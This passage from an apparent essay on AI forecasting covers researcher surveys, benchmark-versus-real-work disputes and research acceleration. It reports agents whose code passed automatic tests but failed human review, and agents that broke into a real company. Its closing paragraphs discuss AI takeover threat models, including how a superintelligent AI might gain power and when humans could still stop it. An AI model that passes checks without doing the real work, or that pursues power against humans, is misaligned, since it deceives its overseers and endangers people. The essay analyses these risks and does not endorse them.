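An older survey shows how much it matters how questions are worded. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about every occupation instead, the 50% date was 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks. Between 38% and 51% of the researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10%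 chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

Panels are less likely than a small group of friends to share the same mistake, but they can still be slow to react. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Its spring survey also came before the Hugging Face attack, the autumn's mathematical proofs and METR's report on Anthropic.

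### Where the disagreements come from

Much of the dispute is about whether test scores carry over to messy work. In 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* disputed that METR's time-horizon chart proves AI will replace most workers within five years. It argued that the study provides little evidence on that question, except against the most aggressive forecasts. That summer, METR had an agent try a few of the real tasks from its trial with programmers. The agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a human review, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025*.

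Whether a forecast looks too slow or too fast can depend on whether it is judged by tests or by real work. The AI Futures Project thinks AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. Ramez Naam calculates that the real jobs agents can do reliably are less than a hundredth as long as in the same scenario. Both could be right, because agents can speed up research while people check their work. A takeover would be messier than any benchmark, since people would be trying to stop it and a single mistake could end it. Naam's measure is therefore closer to what agents would have to do alone, although the July agents broke into a real company that no benchmark had prepared them for.

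People also disagree about whether more training will close the remaining gaps. Those who think it will can point to ARC-AGI-2, where the best score rose from 3% to 95.8% in 18 months, and to many other failures that disappeared. Sceptics can point to work that no program can score, such as designing evaluations or choosing which research question to pursue. Mowshowitz notes that many people regard this "research taste" as the main reason AI companies still need human researchers. A developer could try to train it by rewarding models for ideas that later succeed, but each experiment takes time and computing power, so feedback would be far slower than in mathematics.

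The short timelines depend most on whether faster research keeps making research faster. METR found a clear acceleration at Anthropic. But according to Mother Jones, research that OpenAI published on 18 November found only a small increase in the company's own rate of progress on a similar measure, even though many employees used AI worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI published richer data than METR could. Its result doesn't refute METR's, since Anthropic may have been catching up or may use its models better, but it makes extrapolating from one company to the whole industry riskier.

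Progress can also speed up without any feedback. In April 2026, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures of ability it examined, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. A new method like that may raise the rate of progress only once. Critics of forecasts of fast progress add that recent gains have depended on enormous increases in money and computing power, and that these increases may not continue.

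Finally, people disagree about how quickly a highly capable AI could gain power. Cotra expects superintelligent systems to develop new weapons very quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions, physical limits and deliberate restrictions to slow them down. The biology trial of 2025 gives some support to the second view, since knowing more did not clearly help novices finish the laboratory work, but a system with skilled helpers or its own robots would face fewer obstacles. Even *AI 2027* leaves a gap of two or three years between superintelligence and the earliest move against humans. The AI would need the people who run power stations and chip factories until it had replaced them, and until then they could stop it if they realised in time that something was wrong.
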